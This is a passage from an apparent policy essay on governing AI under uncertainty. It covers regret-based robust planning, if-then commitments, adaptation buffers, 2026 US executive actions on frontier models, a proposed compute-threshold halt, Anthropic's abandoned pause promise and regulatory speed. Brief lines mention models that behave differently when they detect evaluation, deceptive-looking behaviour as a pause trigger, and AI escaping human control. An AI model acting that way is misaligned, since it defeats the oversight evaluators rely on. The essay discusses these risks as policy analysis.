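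Both the spending and the damage are irreversible, and the better choice depends on which loss is larger. Kolt and colleagues argue that for harms that spread, the case for strong action can weaken over time even as the evidence improves. Closing a border against an epidemic helps most before the disease arrives, when officials know least about it.

Waiting is also worthless unless people learn something in the meantime. If the government knew no more after a year, the system would be worth 99 on average and cost 100, so the government would do better not to build it and would have lost the gain of 10 available at the start. Technologists still disagreed about what DeepSeek's success meant for chip controls long after the company published its methods, so the government may learn less in a year than the example assumes.

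Lempert and colleagues add that officials can pretend to be adaptive in order to leave a hard choice to someone else. Flexibility can also be a handicap in bargaining. If two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel has the advantage.

### Objections and replies

Planners who don't try to predict the future still have to choose which futures to test, and that choice can decide the result. Speeding up the fall in pollution by one point did well in all three futures described by a well-known group of environmental researchers, but failed in futures only slightly different from the worst of the three. Testing thousands of futures reduces this problem but does not remove it. Lempert and colleagues began with 5,000 futures and discarded more than half because the population figures in them looked implausible. The 51 failures and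 the odds of nearly ten to one depend on that filter and on the ranges the team chose for growth and costs.

Modelers can also rule out a future without intending to. The team considered a far more detailed global model, International Futures, but its equations assumed that markets would keep working throughout the century. The model could not produce the social collapse that some environmentalists feared, so the team could not have used it to test whether any policy would prevent that collapse.

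They reply that this method at least makes the choice of futures easy to challenge. Critics need only describe one plausible future in which a robust strategy fails, and the analysts can then add it, whereas to challenge a forecast they have to show that it is wrong. This is a good reply if the critics take part in the analysis, but in the 2003 study RAND's own staff played the part of the public.

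A second objection to choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret is that a very unlikely future can determine the choice. Suppose everybody agrees that, in the invented table, training compute has a 60% chance, distillation 39% and new algorithms 1%. Access controls then avoid 67 points of harm on average and general defences 50, but general defences still have the smallest maximum regret.

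Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change which policy it recommends. Suppose a proposed treaty against large training runs would avoid 110 points of harm if training compute is the driver and none otherwise. Its largest regret is 80, so the rule rejects it. But including it raises the largest regret of general defences from 40 to 60, while that of access controls stays at 50. The rule now recommends access controls, although neither policy has changed.

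Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed the rule, recognised several of its faults. When a group uses it, for example, a view counts the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do, and members can influence the result by lying about their beliefs. Lempert and colleagues avoid the worst of these faults by using regret to find the futures in which a strategy fails, rather than applying the rule mechanically. They then ask how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different choice. A future with a 1% chance would rarely be likely enough. Planners still have to judge probabilities, but only at this later stage, when a rough judgement may suffice.

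Choosing a robust plan also means a worse result when the forecast is right. If there is a 60% chance that training compute is the driver, a government that builds general defences instead of controlling chips gives up 9 points on average, and 40 if compute turns out to be the driver. Like an insurance premium, that loss is worth accepting if a failure would be ruinous, but not if the government could easily absorb one. Lempert and colleagues accept that the approach does not suit everyone. An entrepreneur who will risk a great deal for a small chance of a fortune should concentrate on the few futures where that fortune is possible.

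The most serious problem is that the next key driver may not be in any of the futures. A million simulations based on the list of approaches in Müller and Bostrom's survey would not have added large language models to it. RAND's staff suggested surprises as a way of looking beyond such a list, but these were still limited to what they could imagine and what Wonderland could represent.

Planners can partly get around this if they describe each future by which policies fail in it. In the invented table, "new algorithms" could stand for any driver that neither chip controls nor access controls can limit, including ones nobody has thought of. A government can see that it would then have only its general defences, even if it can't name the driver. It would still have to guess how well those defences would work, and the 60 points in the table are based on the assumption that the unknown driver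 leads to familiar kinds of harm.

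## Adaptation and early commitment in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

General defences work well when nobody can identify what will drive AI next. Their supporters often call them adaptable, but others use that word for quite different policies. It helps to distinguish four of them, because a government can be good at one and bad at the rest.

| Approach | What people decide in advance | What they do when the driver changes |
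|---|---|---|
| Revising rules | Who may change a rule, and how | Rewrite the rule |
| If-then commitments | A trigger and the response to it | Carry out the response once a model reaches the trigger |
| Strengthening society | Which defences to build | Often nothing, if the defences still work |
| Reacting case by case | Very little | Decide on the spot |

### Rules that officials can revise

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend a great deal on becoming able to regulate it well. They think that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody yet knows which risks it will bring. Governments need years to hire experts, set up secure ways to share information and draft lawful powers. A government that starts only when the danger is obvious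 will probably regulate late and badly.

To keep rules current, one proposal would let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can usually change a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Its example is the $100 million cost limit in California's vetoed 2024 bill. A few months later, DeepSeek trained R1's base model for far less than that, using about one-thirtieth of the bill's other limit, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To cover such a model, officials would have had to lower both limits a long way without also covering many small developers, which is harder than updating one figure.

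An agency can also change only what the statute allows. The EU's regulators have considerable freedom to decide which models pose systemic risk, but they cannot change the AI Act's choice to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock point out that, as a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one with its own legal duties. They accept that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do, and would limit the powers that lawmakers give agencies.

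Their case for spending is less convincing. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because the stakes are so high that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost. The same reasoning would justify almost any project, including two that work against each other. Their narrower point, that capacity takes years to build, doesn't depend on the spending argument.

Adaptive policy also depends on someone remembering to revise it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviews every three or six months, at which officials would have to consider incidents, near misses and changes to the models they use. The proposal responds to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench a poor rule if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Xavier's framework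 synthesizes other people's work, and he has not tested it.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* has the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

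His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and would have to store the parameters so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

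People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment to put strong protections in place if a model gains a certain capability. Someone who expects the capability next year expects those protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for some tests. The commitment also applies whatever drives progress, whether the model gained the capability from more compute, longer reasoning or distillation.

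It is hard to know when a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they succeed, but nobody can do that safely. Testers can instead have volunteers work with a harmless substitute, or ask the model questions about biology. A simple test can show that a weak model is far from the trigger, but it reveals much less about a strong one. A model may also do better once somebody prompts it differently, retrains it or gives it more tools, so Karnofsky suggests acting when the tests show that the trigger is near.

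He did not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities for long, and thought regulation would eventually have to replace those commitments. According to Mengesha, companies resist precise triggers because a vague policy keeps their managers free to respond to competitors and strengthens their bargaining position with regulators.

The LessWrong essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes the idea further by asking which triggers a careful person would have written in 2020. One it suggests is AI behaviour that looks deceptive or misaligned. Since models have now met or nearly met all of its suggested triggers, the essay concludes that companies should pause. This is weak evidence about what anyone would have promised in 2020, because an essayist choosing triggers after the event can easily choose ones that models have already met. But the essay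 does identify a real danger. Without a written trigger, people can get used to each new capability and keep moving the point at which they would have acted.

### Adaptation buffers and resilience

A third group of writers would put more effort into preparing society for AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most policy on advanced AI concerns the first two steps. *Adaptation* means reducing the damage from the last three while taking the spread of AI as given.

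A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private (*avoidance*). It can train staff to recognise such emails, so that the attempt fails (*defence*). It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful (*remedy*). None of these measures depends on how the criminal's model was made. Bernardi and colleagues call a society *resilient* if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked.

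"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" (2024) predicts that controls on models will weaken because training is getting cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner of CSET distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever models are best at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Only a few companies can afford to work at the frontier, but reaching a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so a government that tried to keep it from spreading would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less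 uranium each year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with enough soil was a suspect.

Toner proposes that governments treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an *adaptation buffer*, and use it to build defences. Short delays in releasing models and earlier warning of what models will soon be able to do would both lengthen the buffer. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner thought the buffer for that danger had already begun.

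The length of a buffer depends on how the capability spreads. At Egan's rate, the compute needed to reproduce a capability halves every eight months, so a group with a tenth of the original compute could reproduce it after about 27 months. If a developer publishes an equally good open-weight model, the group doesn't have to train anything, and the buffer lasts only as long as open models lag behind. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put that lag at a few months at most in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A hospital or a water company could easily take longer than that to replace insecure equipment.

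Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that defences should come first. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Biological attacks also require materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene there, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If a country relies mainly on restricting access to models, a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could leave it with very little protection.

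They admit that fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites in the internet's early years, and that many hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended. They attribute this neglect to the fact that resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. That is also a serious objection to their own proposal. If American government has been bad at this kind of work for decades, it may not improve within a buffer of a few months.

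### The American government since June 2026

The federal government has mostly reacted case by case. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

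The best argument for this approach is speed. Officials acted without waiting for a legislature, and the models were back within 19 days. They also needed no theory of what drives AI, because they could judge each model when it appeared. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created the scaffolding for a workable system of regulation but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order gives the executive very broad discretion and is an attempt to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A statute could address both criticisms by making early access compulsory and stating when officials may hold a model back.

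Secrecy makes the approach harder to defend. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner could not tell which models it covered, who could see it, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. In November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies that had supported Trump because they expected little regulation were unhappy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry would have preferred to go back to rules like President Biden's. Companies can plan around a threshold they dislike, but only if they know what it is.

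Without published criteria, outsiders also can't judge whether officials responded to a real danger, so they learn little from each case. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal government. They rated voluntary testing fairly low on this scale when the executive order was still a rumour. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models would rank much higher, because it restricted a toolmaker through executive action alone.

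### Irreversible choices and the proposed halt

Adaptation works only if people can correct their mistakes, and some choices about AI are permanent. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the parameters. No later rule can recall the copies. Bernardi and colleagues also accept that some risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly.

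AI may also change too quickly for institutions to keep up. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. It makes this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan. If it is right, a government that plans to adapt gradually is betting on slow progress. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

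MIRI's governance team therefore wants governments to commit before the danger is visible. It proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody can build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla describes the agreement's three compute thresholds. The costs below assume an H100 chip running at 40% of full speed and costing $2 an hour.

| Threshold | What the agreement would do | Approximate cost of a run at the threshold |
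|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training | Prohibit larger runs | $1.4 million |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of post-training | Prohibit larger runs | $140,000 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training | Require declaration, approval and oversight of larger runs | $14,000 |

Post-training means later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. The limits are so strict that developers could not train another DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the highest threshold. A small laboratory would need approval for a run that a single eight-chip server could finish in about five weeks.

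The case for the halt rests only on the claims that a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent, that the warning might come too late to act on, and that governments could lift the halt if it proved unnecessary. It doesn't depend on confidence that superintelligence is close. In the earlier example of a chip-tracking system, waiting became a mistake once the chance of irreversible damage passed about 10%. Many people who work on AI put the risk of disaster at least that high.

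But the halt also depends on one driver more than almost any other policy does, because it assumes that dangerous systems will need a lot of training compute. If algorithms keep improving at Egan's rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>22</sup> in about four and a half years. The ceiling would then have to fall to the level at which monitoring now begins. MIRI's proposal would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow these improvements, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect new ideas than to count chips.

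Winter and Bullock think such a treaty has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that research would continue in authoritarian states. They also warn that governments find it hard to leave a regulatory system once they have chosen it, so a halt might last long after the reason for it had gone, and people could die waiting for medicines it delayed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

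Both sides worry about irreversible mistakes, but they disagree about which mistake is more likely and which would be worse. A halt that governments kept for ten years too long would do great harm, but people could still end it, whereas human extinction would be permanent. Supporters of a halt therefore have the better argument for anyone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously, provided the halt would work. Because it depends on compute, there is good reason to doubt that it would work for long.

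### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy was one of the first sets of if-then commitments, and included a promise to pause development if the company's protections fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had passed a trigger. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

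A hypothetical example shows when the first argument holds. Two developers are equally likely to build a very powerful system first. The chance of disaster is 4% if the careful one wins and 10% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 7%. If the careful developer pauses alone, the risk rises to 10%. If both pause until they have better protections, it falls to 1%. A unilateral pause reduces the risk only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to a joint one. Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a lone pause would persuade nobody, but the company had presented its original policy partly as a way to influence others.

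The change was partly foreseeable. In 2024, Karnofsky had recommended "escape clauses" that would release a company from its commitments if a competitor without similar ones was about to overtake it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He welcomes conditions that are made public in advance, but points out that this one only relaxed the commitment.

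Critics saw the change as part of a pattern. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

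The critics have the stronger argument about what such promises are worth. Every company in a close race can give Anthropic's reason, and can give it most easily when a pause would set the company back the most. Governments should therefore not count on voluntary promises to pause when they plan for dangerous models, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic should have paused alone.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of promises to make them harder to drop. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of essential services would record what they would do in particular emergencies, what would trigger each action and what resources they had set aside. Each could also post a bond, which it would lose if the trigger came and it did nothing. The bond would have to be very large to work on its own. If a month's lead is worth $5 billion to a company, a $100 million bond hardly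 changes its decision. The register could still be useful without large bonds, because a company is more likely to pause if it can see that its rivals have promised to do the same.

### How fast a government has to be

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, gives a rough test of whether institutions can keep up. When it was released in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and another of his articles that month.

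| Event or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident in New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Report of a critical safety incident in California | 15 days |
| From the order against Anthropic's models to their return | 19 days |
| Longest early access under the voluntary American framework | 30 days |
| Period for objections to a change in the EU's compute threshold | 3 to 6 months |
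| **Best ARC-AGI-3 score rises from under 1% to over 70%** | **about 8 months** |
| From California's veto of its first bill to its second bill taking effect | 15 months |
| From the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its adoption | 38 months |

The score rose by about 9 points a month on average. Suppose lawmakers had wanted new duties in force by the time it reached 70%. A 15-month process would have had to start seven months before the test existed. With a draft ready and the EU's three-month objection period, lawmakers could have waited until the score was about 44%, and with a power they could use in 30 days, until it was about 61%.

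The real scores rose in jumps whenever a company released a better model, so officials could have seen a low score one week and a much higher one the next. This makes early access more valuable, since it would let officials see a jump before the public did.

This one test is limited evidence. Its designers chose games that the models of the time could not play, and scores on such tests often climb steeply once models start to succeed. Epoch AI's broader index rose by about 18 points between early 2026 and November, which was fast but far less dramatic than a rise from almost zero. Skill at unfamiliar games also does not show how close a model is to helping with a weapon.

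Even so, the comparison supports the speed objection against any plan that relies on amending a statute after a new capability appears, but not against triggers and powers that lawmakers approve beforehand. Those would have trouble keeping pace only if AI began to speed up its own development considerably. If the same rise took eight weeks instead of eight months, 30 days would be about half the available time, and governments would depend almost entirely on what they had already built.

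The short reporting deadlines also do not show how long it takes to amend a law. After a developer reports a problem within 72 hours, officials still have to understand the report and have the power to act on it.

### Policies that depend least on the driver

Incident reporting is useful regardless of what makes models better, because it covers what models have done. It also takes little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. But the duty to report can still depend indirectly on what makes models better, as it does in the state laws that exempt models below a compute threshold.

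A definition can be too narrow in other ways. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that European regulators will miss serious incidents unless they interpret their rules broadly. It cites an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a May 2026 incident involving the shared software library RubyGems, and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Reporting also helps little if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

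Access for outside evaluators lets a government see a capability directly, without first working out which input produced it. Companies have to protect their models while outsiders test them, and they may lose time. At the rate Epoch AI's index rose in 2026, a 30-day delay sets a developer back nearly two points. That is a modest setback, though it matters more in a close race. Evaluators can still miss a capability that better prompting would have revealed, or test a model that behaves differently because it detects the test.

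A voluntary arrangement can also leave governments without access to AI models. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute was not getting the best models before release, and Bernardi and colleagues report that companies partly blamed the difficulty of dealing with institutes in several countries. The American framework could make this problem worse if it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

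Governments need expert staff to interpret incident reports and run evaluations, and these staff can move to a new problem when the driver of AI progress changes. Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its institute. That is less than the $140 million cost of a single training run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Experts can also share the mistaken beliefs of their field, and the specialists in Wise's study forecast their own fields no better than other people did. An agency would therefore benefit from hiring some people who doubt the prevailing approach. Even then, ministers can ignore good advice.

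General defences depend least on what drives AI, but they are by far the most expensive. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness, and Congress did not provide most of the money. Karnofsky cites an estimate that Covid-19 had reduced world economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. On those figures, the plan would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of one similar pandemic by about half a percentage point, even without counting lives saved. Most of that benefit would have gone to other countries, which helps explain why Congress was reluctant to pay for it.

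Vaccines, disease monitoring and secure software would be worth having even if AI progress stopped. But they protect against familiar kinds of attack, and might do very little against an AI system that could find its own way around them. A government that takes this possibility seriously also needs a way to stop the most dangerous models from being built, and every detailed proposal so far for doing that relies partly on controlling compute.
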